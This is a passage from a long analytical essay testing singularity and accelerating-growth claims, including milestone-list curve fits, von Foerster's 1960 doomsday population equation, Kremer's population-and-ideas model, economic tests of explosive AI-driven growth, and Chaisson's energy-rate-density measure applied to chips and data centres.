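Korotayev reads t*, which falls in the late 2020s, as a sign that acceleration is ending rather than as the date of an explosion, and he thinks the slowdown has already begun. He bases this on world population, which followed a hyperbola with almost the same singular date until the early 1970s, then departed from it several decades before that date. *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle* (Nazaretyan, 2017) uses similar calculations but expects a turning point for the whole planet near the middle of the century. Korotayev's reading is more plausible, because no real rate can become infinite. But it depends on the comparison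 with population, since a hyperbola fitted to past milestones contains no slowdown.

### Modis's S-curve and the dates it gave

Modis had proposed a slowdown from the start. He assumed that all his milestones are equally important, and defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added is then inversely proportional to that time, so his charts of "complexity" show the same rate that Korotayev plotted. He fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped growth rate of a logistic to this quantity as a function of milestone number.

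The exponential and the logistic both fitted acceptably, but the logistic, which reached its maximum rate around 1990, fitted somewhat better. But up to the Renaissance the fitted logistic stays within about 10 per cent of an exponential, so only the last few gaps between milestones can distinguish them. The exponential implies gaps of about 130, 61 and 29 years after the industrial revolution, and Modis's dates give 125, 50 and 45. Much of the case for a slowdown therefore rests on the 45 years between his 1950 milestone (nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor) and his 1995 milestone (the Internet). If he had chosen the personal computers of the late 1970s instead of the Internet, that gap would have matched the exponential almost exactly.

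The fits did give dates. In the table, the gaps are counted forward from the 1995 milestone. The figures for Korotayev's hyperbola come from applying his equation literally, which he does not do himself.

| Fit | Next milestone | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis's exponential | 2008 | 2015 | 2018 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 2012 | 2020 | 2024 |
| Modis's logistic | 2033 | 2078 | 2147 |

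In 2002 Modis counted from 2000, so his first logistic date was 2038. The starting year makes little difference to the exponential, which puts all remaining milestones before 2026 either way.

Modis already considered the exponential milestones overdue in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012). About twenty years after his original article, he wrote in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change—An Update* that three should have appeared by then and that none had. This would be a clear failure of the exponential forecast if people agreed on what a milestone is. But a defender could match the forecast dates of 2008, 2015 and 2018 with the smartphone, CRISPR gene editing and the neural-network design behind modern chatbots, each within about three years of its date. Modis could answer that none of these compares with the transistor. Neither side could settle the matter, because nobody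 had written down a standard of importance before the dates arrived.

The same problem affects the logistic forecast. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a new milestone, 28 years after the Internet. The exponential had predicted a gap of 13 years and the logistic 38, so the logistic was closer. If the milestone were dated to 2012, when neural networks began to win image-recognition contests, the exponential would be closer. Modis says he dates milestones by when society began to feel their impact significantly, which leaves a lot of room for judgement.

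For the 2025 article he drew up a new series of 14 milestones, starting with the domestication of fire. He pooled 128 events from Sagan, the biochemist Paul Boyer, an earlier list of his own and ChatGPT, which supplied 25. He also emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Four scientists, two of them laureates, each suggested one or two additions after seeing his list. The scientists' suggestions and ChatGPT's events are weak checks on his choices, because the scientists started from his selection and ChatGPT's training data probably included many similar popular timelines.

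Modis's forecasts for AI have also changed. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity* (2023), he expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the Internet, but in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026), he expects it to add more. On his definition, this means only that the milestone after AI will come in slightly under 28 years rather than slightly over. All his recent versions put that milestone at about 2050 to 2052, so no one can check the forecast soon.

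*Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* points out that Modis's series could be either the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity. In *Expansion and Integration Phases in the Major Stages of Big History*, LePoire splits the same history into three logistic stages, for life, humans and civilisation. Each begins with rapid expansion and ends with slower integration. Modis had earlier drawn seven small S-curves through his 28 milestones. He said he placed them by eye because there were too few points to fit. With so few events, adding curves nearly always improves the match, so a better match is not evidence for the stages.

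### Random events that appear to accelerate

All these fits assume that the lists sample the past evenly. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2007), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested that the lists may instead reflect how people remember the past. We remember last year in detail, the last century in outline, and the whole Jurassic as a single entry, so milestones could seem to come faster even if they didn't.

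Suppose that important events happen at a constant rate and that an event's chance of getting onto a list is inversely proportional to its age. An event from 100 years ago is then ten times as likely to be listed as one from 1,000 years ago. But there are ten times as many years between 1,000 and 10,000 years ago as between 100 and 1,000, so both periods contribute the same number of listed events on average. The listed dates are therefore spread evenly over a logarithmic scale.

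Suppose a list averages one event each time age changes by a factor of e (about 2.72). The expected number of events between age A and a smaller age fA is then ln(1/f), and the chance that there are none is exp(−ln(1/f)), which equals f. We can therefore generate such a list by multiplying the age of each event by a random number between 0 and 1 to get the age of the next.

A reader can do this on a calculator, using successive pairs of π's decimal digits as the random numbers: 0.14, 0.15, 0.92, 0.65, 0.35 and so on.

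1. Start with an event 10 billion years ago.
2. Multiply by 0.14 to put the next event at 1.4 billion years ago, then by 0.15 to put the third at 210 million.
3. Continue in the same way, to 193 million, 126 million, 44 million and so on. The twenty-sixth event comes out at 5.5 years ago.
4. Subtract each age from the one before it to get the gaps, and plot the gaps against the ages on logarithmic scales.

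The gaps between milestones shrink from 8.6 billion years to 50 years, although nothing in the underlying history has sped up. A straight line fitted to the points has a slope of 1.02 and an R² of 0.984.

Real lists fit a hyperbola more closely than the simulated list does, but their compilers don't choose events at random. They rarely include two that are very close together. If we imitate this by going through the simulated list and dropping any event more than two-thirds as old as the last one kept, 18 events remain and the fit is almost as good as Korotayev's.

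| Series | Events | Exponent β | R² | Rate becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil | 27 | 1.003 | 0.9989 | 2029 |
| Panov | 20 | 1.01 | 0.9991 | 2027 |
| Digits of π | 26 | 1.02 | 0.984 | At the present, by assumption |
| Digits of π, close events dropped | 18 | 1.00 | 0.9985 | At the present, by assumption |

Other random numbers would give slightly different values, but R² would nearly always be high, because the gap after an event cannot be longer than the event's age and is usually a sizeable fraction of it. When the ages span nine orders of magnitude, the gaps must span about as many.

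The simulation also explains a ratio that Panov found. Each of his phases was shorter than the previous one by an average factor of 2.67, and he wondered whether the closeness of this number to e had a deeper meaning. Any list of 20 events spaced fairly evenly on a logarithmic scale, from 4 billion years ago to the last few decades, has a factor of about 2.7. With 40 events over the same span, the factor would be about 1.6.

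### Independent lists and a fairer test

Korotayev's best reply is that the two series agree. He had serious doubts about both authors' choices and dates, and says he took their calculations seriously only when he found that the same equation described both. This agreement makes it unlikely that Modis or Panov arranged his events to produce a particular curve. But comparing independent lists cannot remove a bias that their authors share, and both men looked back from around 2000. Two lists with the same recency bias would both give an exponent near 1, a singular date near the time of writing, and similar values of C. Evenly spaced lists of their lengths would give a C of about 1.9 for Modis and 1.6 for Panov, not far from the 2.05 and 1.89 that Korotayev found.

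Archaeology gives the proponents a better argument. Early humans made much the same kind of stone hand axe for over a million years, and archaeologists have found so many of them that forgotten inventions probably don't explain the lack of novelty. Technology changes faster now, which is good evidence of acceleration during human prehistory and history, but it doesn't show that one equation covers 4 billion years or that its singular date means anything.

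The two explanations make different predictions about lists written at other times. If the hyperbola is real, the singular date should stay in the 2020s no matter who compiles the list or when. If it comes from recency bias, the date should move forward with the compiler. The little evidence available is mixed. Korotayev reports that the historian Henry Adams tried a calculation of this kind in 1909 and got 1921 by one method and 2025 by another. The peak of Modis's logistic moved from about 1990 in his 2002 article to about 2015 in his 2026 one, if we interpolate between milestones as he did in 2002. That shift is about as long as the 24 years between the articles, although he also changed the list.

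Researchers could test this properly by fitting the same curve to chronologies published in, say, 1800, 1850, 1900 and 1950. Cutting a modern list off at 1900 would not work as a hindcast, because someone living around 2000 would still have chosen the remaining events.

They could also select events blind. One team would define importance in advance by measurable effects, such as how many people or species an event affected and how much it changed their use of energy. A second team would collect candidate events, searching each period equally thoroughly. Raters would then score descriptions with the dates and familiar names removed, before anyone calculated the gaps. If the gaps still shrank in proportion to age, recency bias in the raters could not be the cause. If they shrank much less, recency bias would explain much of the straight line.

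Even blind selection would not remove every bias towards the present, because physical evidence is also lost over time. Old rocks are scarcer than young ones, and soft-bodied animals and wooden tools seldom survive, so nobody can list an event from 2 billion years ago if no evidence of it remains. Blind selection would therefore be most informative for the last few thousand years, for which written records and excavations are plentiful.

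## Hyperbolic growth of population and output

World population is a better test of hyperbolic growth than a list of milestones, because a head count doesn't depend on anyone's view of which events matter. It also produced one of the first dated singularities. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. They fitted this curve to them, where N is the number of people and t is the year:

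N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The curve typically missed the population estimates by about 7 per cent. It reaches infinity at 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, and the article's full title gives the date as Friday, 13 November 2026. 13 November is also von Foerster's birthday. The historian Alan MacEachern, who studied von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, and that he defended the article in print and never admitted it was a joke. Even if it was one, the equation makes numerical predictions that we can check.

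### How the doomsday equation did

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, lists 2.52 billion people for 1950 and 3.02 billion for 1960, which is growth of 1.8 per cent a year. The third column of the table is a null model that continues this rate from 1960. The last column gives UN estimates. All figures are in billions.

| Year | Doomsday equation | Constant growth at the 1950s rate | Actual |
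|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

About 8.3 billion people were alive on the forecast date, according to Pielke (2026) in *Doomsday Friday*. The forecast's margin of error is too small to explain the discrepancy. If we move the date when the curve reaches infinity 5.5 years later and leave the other numbers unchanged, the curve still gives about 15 billion for 2020.

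According to Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026), the economist Javier Birchenall claimed in an October 2026 essay for *Science* that the hyperbola did better than the official projections of the 1960s and 1970s, which were repeatedly too low. This is more careful than the claim in many accounts that the equation was remarkably accurate for thirty years. Ordinary exponential growth was more accurate than the hyperbola in every year in the table, but it had the advantage of starting from the 1960 count, when the hyperbola was already about 8 per cent too low.

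Sources differ slightly on when the population fell below the curve. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) puts it around 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* has the population still above the curve in 1994. On current UN estimates, the population fell below the curve in about 1994.

Growth rates show the break much earlier. On Kremer's figures, population grew by 2.0 per cent a year in the 1960s, when the equation implied 1.6 per cent. In the 1970s the actual rate was slightly below 1.9 per cent and the implied rate was slightly above it. By the 1980s the actual rate was 1.8 per cent, while the implied rate was 2.4 per cent. The acceleration had therefore stopped by the 1970s, but population had started out above the curve, so the totals did not reveal the change for another twenty years. The mathematical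 biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science (2026) that the growth rate peaked in the early 1960s, so von Foerster's description stopped being accurate around the time he made it.

One early objection was that the human population cannot double in less than nine months. This is true, and The Week (2026) reports that demographers have pointed it out. But the equation's doubling time is about half the time left until doomsday, so it does not fall to nine months until the middle of 2025, and the objection could not have revealed the error before then.

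### More people, more ideas

Most animal populations grow more slowly as they become crowded. Von Foerster and his students thought humans were different because they communicate and form "coalitions" against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. Kremer turned this into an economic model with three parts.

1. Output is Y = A·p^α, where A is the level of technology, p is population and α is a number below 1. Land is fixed, so each extra worker adds less than the one before.
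2. Following Malthus, population rises whenever income per head is above subsistence, until it is back at subsistence. Better technology therefore produces more people, with no lasting gain in income. Population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, or three times as fast if α is two-thirds.
3. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists. The growth rate of technology is therefore g·p, where g is research productivity per person.

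Together these give a population growth rate of g·p/(1 − α), which is proportional to population. This is the hyperbolic equation from the first section with e equal to 1, almost exactly what von Foerster and his students had fitted.

Kremer tested the model on 37 periods going back to one million BC. Annual population growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed close to zero growth at zero population, as the model requires. The R² was 0.92, but the modern periods dominate that figure, and it fell to 0.62 when he gave longer periods more weight. Growth also rose with population in three other sets of population estimates.

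Kremer also considered a rival model that matters for Kurzweil, in which technology accelerates purely because of its own level, regardless of population. To match the population record, the growth rate of technology would have to rise eightfold each time technology doubled. Technology has roughly doubled since the Second World War, but its growth rate has not risen nearly that much. He concluded that a model in which people do the research fits the history of population much better than one in which existing knowledge alone drives growth.

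### Regions cut off after the ice age

A correlation in a single world history isn't enough to show whether population growth caused technological progress. Kremer found a case closer to an experiment. Around 10,000 BC, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges, leaving several populations with similar tools and almost no contact until after 1492. If each region's initial population was proportional to its land area, the largest region should have had the most inventors and advanced the fastest.

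The last column of the table shows the density his equation gives when he sets its one free parameter to match the Old World.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Kremer's equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85, by construction |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The regions ranked in the same order by technology as by land area. The Americas had cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had hunter-gatherers with boomerangs and spear-throwers. The Tasmanians had neither tool and had lost the ability to make bone tools. On nearby Flinders Island, which covers about 680 square kilometres, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would rank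 in this order only one time in 24.

A one in 24 chance of getting the ranking right at random is respectable evidence from four cases, but a bigger region also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more varied climates, which would produce the same ranking. The equation fits the numbers less well than the order, giving the Americas less than a sixth of their actual density. To match the Old World, Kremer also needed an effect of population on growth about six times as strong as the one in his regressions. He suggests that errors in the early population figures, differences in land quality and the long isolation of sub-Saharan Africa might explain some of these discrepancies.

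### Why the loop broke

In Kremer's simple model, people stay at subsistence forever, which is plainly wrong for the last two centuries. His fuller version limits how fast population can grow. Technology improves faster as population rises, and eventually population can't keep up, so income per person begins to climb. At low incomes, people raise more surviving children as they get richer, but at high incomes they have fewer, partly because their time is worth more and partly because they spend more on educating each child. Population growth therefore peaks and then declines, a pattern demographers call the demographic transition.

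The model explains the failure of the doomsday equation without a famine or a war, but only after the fact. Kremer published it in 1993, when growth had been slowing for about thirty years, and he did not derive a date for the peak.

Later figures are consistent with his claim about the direction. Women worldwide had about four children each in the mid-1970s and have about 2.2 now, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*, and the UN expects population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Von Foerster and his students had called for a "peoplo-stat", some form of social control that would cut the birth rate to half its 1960 level. The birth rate has since fallen by slightly more than half, mostly because families chose to have fewer children.

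The break also matters for technology. In a version of the model that Kremer takes from the economist Charles Jones, ideas become harder to find as technology advances, so technology can keep growing at a steady rate only if the number of researchers keeps growing. So far, that number has kept growing because a larger share of people have gone into research. That share cannot rise forever, so this model predicts that progress will slow as population levels off, unless something other than people can do the research.

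### Growth modes and a random hyperbola

The economist Robin Hanson thought that the record of world output showed a few sudden jumps in the growth rate. Hanson (2000) fitted two million years of estimated world product with three exponential growth modes, whose doubling times were 224,000 years for hunting, 909 years for farming and 6.3 years for industry. Growth in each later mode was between 100 and 250 times as fast as in the one before. If there were another jump of that size, the world economy would double about every two weeks.

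Hanson called this suggestion weak, and it has to be, because it rests on only two earlier jumps. His prediction for the industrial mode has also done poorly so far. In his model, the world is still moving from farming to industry, and growth should rise towards about 11 per cent a year as that transition continues. World output was growing by 3 to 4 per cent a year when he wrote and has recently grown by about 3 per cent a year.

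David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, returned to the hyperbolic model and added random shocks that push output above or below its expected path. The shocks produce a range of possible dates for the explosion and make it possible to measure how surprising any stretch of history is under the model. Fitted to world product from 10,000 BC to 2019, the model gave a median date of 2047. Roodman estimated e at about 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 per cent.

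World output grew roughly sevenfold between 1960 and 2019, but its growth rate fell from about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s to about 3 per cent. On Roodman's estimate, that increase in output should have nearly tripled the growth rate. Without shocks, output following a hyperbola with his exponent and reaching infinity in 2047 would have been growing by about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. Starting from the actual 3 per cent, the same equation reaches infinity around 2080.

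Roodman's model still gives the earlier date because it predicts growth from the size of the economy alone. It attributes half a century of slow growth to chance, so the slowdown isn't evidence about next year's growth. Kremer's account of falling fertility is a better explanation because it identifies a cause of the slowdown that still applies. Roodman didn't expect infinite output either. He interpreted the result as a sign that the economy's long-run path is unstable, and he showed that output can collapse in a similar model if growth uses up natural resources.

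### How much do we know about ancient growth?

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, examined the evidence behind these fits in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He accepted that growth rates rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but found very little support for hyperbolic growth in earlier periods. The ancient figures are so uncertain that a single speed-up around then explains the record about as well as a hyperbola does.

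The data sets are also less independent than they look. Kremer took most of his figures from a 1978 population atlas by McEvedy and Jones. The economist Angus Maddison's widely used estimates draw heavily on the same atlas for every date before 1500, according to *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a research note for the book *What We Owe the Future*. DeLong (1998), whose series Hanson used, took his population figures from Kremer.

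Another problem is that, for the distant past, a hyperbola in world product largely repeats the population hyperbola. DeLong had no measurements of ancient income, so he estimated it from population growth, using a relation between the two that held from about 1850 to 1950. His method therefore gives higher income per person in centuries when population grew faster.

Kremer had answered part of this in advance. He argued that random errors in the population figures would tend to hide his result, because an estimate that is too low in one period makes the next period's growth look too high, and that early growth rates were so small that even large percentage errors hardly matter. On his figures, population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year before 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent from then until AD 1, and by 0.073 per cent from AD 1 to 1600. If the 10,000 BC estimate of four million is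 wrong by a factor of three, the middle rate is between 0.027 and 0.049 per cent, and the order of the three rates doesn't change.

This is a good defence of acceleration in general but a much weaker one of a smooth hyperbola, because the growth rate rose and fell within the farming era. Kremer's figures imply population growth of 0.12 per cent a year in the last millennium BC, 0.04 per cent in the first millennium AD and 0.09 per cent from 1000 to 1500. Population was several times larger at the end of this period than at the start, but it was growing more slowly.

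When e is 1, the hyperbola from the first section makes 1/N fall in a straight line to zero, so any two estimates of N give a date when N becomes infinite. The table calculates this date from pairs of estimates in Kremer's list, a simple hindcast that makes the difficulty clearer.

| Estimates used | Population (millions) | Date of infinite population |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 BC and 200 BC | 50 and 150 | about AD 200 |
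| AD 1 and 800 | 170 and 220 | about 3500 |
| 1500 and 1800 | 425 and 900 | 2068 |
| 1800 and 1900 | 900 and 1,625 | 2024 |
| 1950 and 1970 | 2,516 and 3,693 | 2013 |
| 1970 and 1990 | 3,693 and 5,333 | 2035 |

A forecast from two points is crude, but Birchenall reached a similar conclusion by his own method. He found that someone in 200 BC who extended the trend since the start of farming would have expected the population to reach today's level by the year 1000. Von Foerster and his students claimed that Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, but it seems he would have needed the constants they estimated from data up to 1958. With only the figures for AD 1 and 800, he would have been wrong by about 1,500 years.

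The dates stabilize only after 1800, so Garfinkel is right that the case for a single curve rests mostly on modern data. The ancient figures are still good enough to show that farming populations grew much faster than hunting populations had.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), Nordhaus asked what we should see in ordinary economic statistics if computers were about to cause explosive growth.

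The outcome in his model depends on how easily firms can replace workers and other equipment with computing, which keeps getting cheaper. If they can do so easily, they will spend a growing share of their money on computing, and the economy will eventually grow as fast as its fastest-growing part. If they can't, the slower-growing parts limit overall growth, and computing becomes a smaller share of spending even as people use more of it. The same applies to consumers choosing between information goods and everything else.

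He set out seven tests, mostly on American data, and two supported a singularity. Capital's share of national income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but slowly, and extending the trends did not bring a singularity before about 2100. The other five tests failed. Neither productivity growth nor wage growth had accelerated, and the value of capital was not rising relative to the value of output. Consumers had not shifted their spending towards the goods whose prices were falling fastest.

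These tests meet the criteria set out earlier unusually well, because Nordhaus named the quantities and said which way each should move. Checking several quantities together also makes it less likely that a change with some other cause will be mistaken for accelerating growth. For instance, capital's share of income can rise because companies face less competition, but that would not also speed up productivity growth. His data mostly predate modern AI, so the negative results apply to computers and the internet up to the 2010s. Economists can repeat the tests as new figures come out.

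### Could AI restore the loop?

Kremer's loop depends on more output producing more researchers, which stopped happening when richer families had fewer children. In *1960*, a blog post he marked as very speculative, Alexander (2019) argues that AI might restore this link, because a company could then add researchers directly by buying more computers.

Whether growth would become hyperbolic again depends on the share of income that goes to machines, β, and on how strongly research improves technology, r. With the number of people fixed, let output be A·K^β, where A is the level of technology and K is the stock of machines, including computers that do research. The share β is now about 0.4, and a 1 per cent increase in research effort eventually raises A by r per cent. If machines do all the research, A grows in line with K^r and output in line with K^(β + r). If people also invest a constant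 share of output in new machines, growth is hyperbolic when β + r is above 1.

Kremer's figures for the modern economy imply that r is about 2, in which case automating research would be more than enough to make growth explode. But he compared technology with total population, and the number of researchers has risen much faster than population. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured research effort directly in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found that the productivity of American research halved about every 13 years. Their estimate for the whole economy implies an r of only about 0.3. The total is then about 0.7, and growth would not explode even if computers did all the research. Machines would also have to take over enough other work to raise β to about 0.7.

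This simplified calculation assumes that AI research would face the same diminishing returns as human research. It also omits tasks that only people can do, which could limit growth even with β at 0.9. It still shows why economists who agree about what AI will be able to do can disagree about growth.

Some economists have looked to financial markets for early signs of explosive growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so if investors expected such growth, long-term interest rates should rise well above inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, argued that the low rates of the time showed that investors did not expect explosive growth in the next few decades. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined bond yields around major AI releases in 2023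 and 2024 and found that long-term yields tended to fall, whereas expectations of faster growth should raise them. Investors can be wrong, however, and few in 1960 would have foreseen the fall in birth rates.

Birchenall also applies the lesson of the failed 1960 population forecast to AI. Alto Adige's *Un flop la stima del 1960 sulla crescita record della popolazione* reports his argument that progress may be rapid without having to keep accelerating. To make the point, he extended Japan's present population decline of 0.77 per cent a year to the whole world and found that the last human would disappear on Tuesday, 5 May 3108. His warning applies to anyone who simply extends a curve of AI progress (a later section covers hyperbolas fitted to AI measures). It has less force against the restored loop, which predicts that if machines take over most research and much other work, world growth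 should rise well above its usual range. World growth was still a little over 3 per cent in 2025.

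## Smart's prediction that computing becomes denser and more efficient

Smart's model doesn't depend on how fast populations or economies grow, so the slowdowns in both don't affect it. His main prediction about technology is STEM compression, the trend towards denser and more efficient computing. This is the easiest part of his model to check because we can compare the power and speed of computers back to the 1940s. But Smart calls STEM compression a "developmental" process, and his definition of that word affects whether a failed prediction would count against him.

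### Development defined by predictability

In his chapter in Dick and Lupisella's book, Smart suggests that unpredictability may be the most useful mark of an evolutionary process, and predictability the most useful mark of a developmental one. But if he calls whatever proves predictable "developmental", the statement that developmental outcomes are predictable is true by definition and so isn't a discovery. Suppose he predicts that computers will keep getting denser, and they stop. He could keep his model by saying that density turned out to be an evolutionary detail, or that it is developmental but nobody had the right theory to predict it.

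The definition also covers too much. A physicist can't predict when a particular carbon-14 atom will decay, but can predict very accurately that half of a large sample will decay in about 5,700 years. Radioactive decay therefore has the unpredictable details and predictable overall result that Smart requires. But the overall result is predictable only because the sample contains many independent atoms, and the process involves no inherited instructions or anything like the development of an embryo.

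Biologists have other ways to recognise development. An embryo inherits instructions, and the organism it becomes matures, reproduces, ages and dies. Smart lists these stages himself. He could call only processes with such a life cycle "developmental", and then test whether they are more predictable than others. This definition would be hard to apply to the universe, because nobody has seen a universe reproduce.

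Evo Devo Universe, a research community that Smart co-founded, suggests growing stability as another mark of development. Its example is that the miscarriage rate falls from 40 per cent in the first week of pregnancy to 0.1 per cent in week 42, as more complex networks form and stabilise the fetus. Part of this fall probably occurs because embryos with fatal defects die early, so the survivors are healthier on average even if no single embryo has become more stable.

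The circularity matters less when Smart names a trend in advance and doesn't reclassify it later. He has named the trend towards denser and more efficient computing, so its failure would count against his model.

### The 95/5 rule

Smart's 95/5 rule is a guess about how much of a complex system is predictable. He proposes that, on average, about 95 per cent of the information needed to describe how such a system forms and controls itself concerns local, unpredictable processes. The other 5 per cent concerns processes that act on the whole system and lead to predictable results.

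Smart gives two main examples from biology. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* has about 13,000 genes, and perhaps 2 to 3 per cent of them belong to the "toolkit" that guides its development. These genes change very little over long periods, while the rest vary much more. In a growing organ, a biologist could specify in advance where only a small fraction of the cells will end up. He thinks that where the other 95 per cent or more end up depends on chance.

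A share of genes and a share of cells are different quantities, and neither is a share of information, so even close agreement between them would mean little. Slow change is also a poor way to identify developmental genes, because some of the slowest-changing genes encode the machinery that makes proteins, which works in adult cells as well as embryonic ones. The roundworm *C. elegans* is a clear exception to the rule for cells, since nearly all of an adult hermaphrodite's 959 body cells arise through the same sequence of divisions in every worm. Smart could reply that 95 per cent is only an average, but he would then need a representative sample of systems to average over.

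The share also depends on how finely we describe the system, so nobody can measure the 5 per cent until someone fixes the list of features. For example, we can predict an identical twin's height, eye colour and blood group very well from the other twin's. If we add the position of every ridge on their fingertips and every connection in their brains, almost all the features on the list become unpredictable.

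A researcher could test the rule by choosing 50 complex systems at random and fixing a list of features for each. Other researchers would then predict those features from earlier cases of the same kind and calculate how much of the variation they had predicted. An average of 30 per cent would refute the rule. Results scattered from 1 to 90 per cent would also refute it, because the average would then describe hardly any of the systems.

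Smart says the reasons for the rule are unclear. He acknowledges that scientists may be biased towards describing evolutionary processes, in which case the figure would reflect that bias rather than the systems they study.

### Efficiency and density can move apart

STEM compression combines two claims. The efficiency claim is that leading systems use less space, time, energy and matter for a standard computation. The density claim is that they become more localised in space, work faster, and have denser flows of energy and matter.

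For energy, density and efficiency are separate quantities. Let e be the energy a machine uses per computation, and let c be the number of computations per second in each gram of the machine. The power flowing through each gram is e × c. Improving efficiency lowers e, which by itself reduces the power per gram. Power per gram rises only if c grows faster than e shrinks.

Smart's prediction requires efficiency and the density of energy flow (power per gram) to rise together over the long run, which is a stronger claim than predicting either alone. If a laptop maker halves the energy per computation and keeps the speed and weight the same, efficiency doubles but the density of energy flow halves. A gamer who runs a chip above its rated speed usually gets more power per gram but fewer computations per joule. Computer engineers already treat efficiency and density separately. An article in ACM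 Queue, a computing magazine, proposes separate measures of performance per unit of power and performance per unit of space.

Smart supports both claims with a broad history of the universe. Matter was once spread throughout space, and the most complex activity later moved to galaxies, then to stars, planets, the thin layer of life on a planet's surface, cities and finally computers. He adds that each new platform stores and processes information with weaker forces. Strong nuclear forces hold atomic nuclei together, much weaker chemical bonds hold molecules together, and a chip works by switching small flows of electrons. Smart selected the items in this series after the fact, as the compilers of milestone lists did, so measurements of actual machines provide a better test, even though the series may describe the past fairly.

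### Chaisson's measure of power per gram

Smart's figures for energy density come from the astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who proposed energy rate density, or Phi, as a measure of complexity. Phi is the energy flowing through a system per second per gram, which Chaisson gives in ergs. Dividing his figures by 10,000 converts them to watts per kilogram (Chaisson, 2011, *Energy Rate Density. II. Probing Further a New Complexity Metric*). The table shows most of the values that Smart takes from Chaisson's earlier work.

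| System | Phi (erg per second per gram) | Watts per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Milky Way | 0.5 | 0.00005 |
| Sun | 2 | 0.0002 |
| Plants | 900 | 0.09 |
| Human body | 2 × 10^4 | 2 |
| Human brain | 1.5 × 10^5 | 15 |
| Modern society | 5 × 10^5 | 50 |
| Intel 8080 chip (1970s) | 10^10 | 1 million |
| Pentium II chip (1990s) | 10^11 | 10 million |

A houseplant ranks far above the Sun because each gram of the Sun releases very little energy. The Sun is bright only because its mass is enormous.

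Smart treats Phi as a rough measure of how fast a system can learn. He forecasts that fully autonomous computers will have a Phi of at least 10^12, which he describes as seven orders of magnitude above human society. The gap in his own table is a little over six orders, and elsewhere in the chapter he puts society at about 10^7, which would reduce the gap to five. He uses a ratio of ten million to calculate that such computers could repeat 500 million years of animal evolution in as little as 50 years.

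Chaisson's main argument for Phi is that energy is much easier to measure than information or entropy. This is true, and it helps when comparing things as different as stars and animals. Solis, in *Reexamining “Free Energy Rate Density” as a Complexity Metric*, calls Chaisson's book *Cosmic Evolution* pioneering because it offered a way to quantify complexity at all.

But a measure can be precise without measuring complexity. The tungsten filament in an old 60-watt light bulb weighs roughly 18 milligrams, which gives it a Phi of about 3 × 10^10. That is higher than the Phi of the Intel 8080 and 200,000 times that of the human brain. Birds also have a higher Phi than humans. One explanation, from the personal website web3.lu, is that birds move in three dimensions. Flying takes a lot of power, but that doesn't mean a sparrow is more complex than a person.

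Chaisson partly answers this in his own chapter in Dick and Lupisella, where he argues that organised systems need an optimum flow of energy, since too little starves a system and too much destroys it. If he is right, a higher Phi doesn't always mean greater complexity, and we have no reason to expect Phi to rise without limit.

### One computer, many values of Phi

The values for chips are so high largely because they count only a small part of the computer's mass. An early Pentium II used about 43 watts. For its Phi to be 10^11, the mass would have to be about 4 milligrams. The whole piece of silicon weighed about a third of a gram, so the figure must include only a layer roughly 9 micrometres thick. Counting all the silicon lowers Phi to about 10^9.

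The next table repeats the calculation for recent Nvidia hardware. The first three rows use the RTX 5090 graphics card, whose chip has an area of 750 square millimetres. The next two use AI systems with 8 and 72 Blackwell processors. The last row is an invented example of a 100-megawatt data centre that weighs 100,000 tonnes, including the building.

| What we include | Power | Mass | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
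| Top 9 micrometres of the chip | 575 W | 0.016 g | 4 × 10^11 |
| Whole chip | 575 W | 1.3 g | 4 × 10^9 |
| Whole graphics card | 575 W | 1.8 kg | 3 × 10^6 |
| DGX B200 server | 14.3 kW | 142 kg | 1 × 10^6 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 120 kW | 1.36 tonnes | 9 × 10^5 |
| Data centre with building | 100 MW | 100,000 tonnes | 1 × 10^4 |

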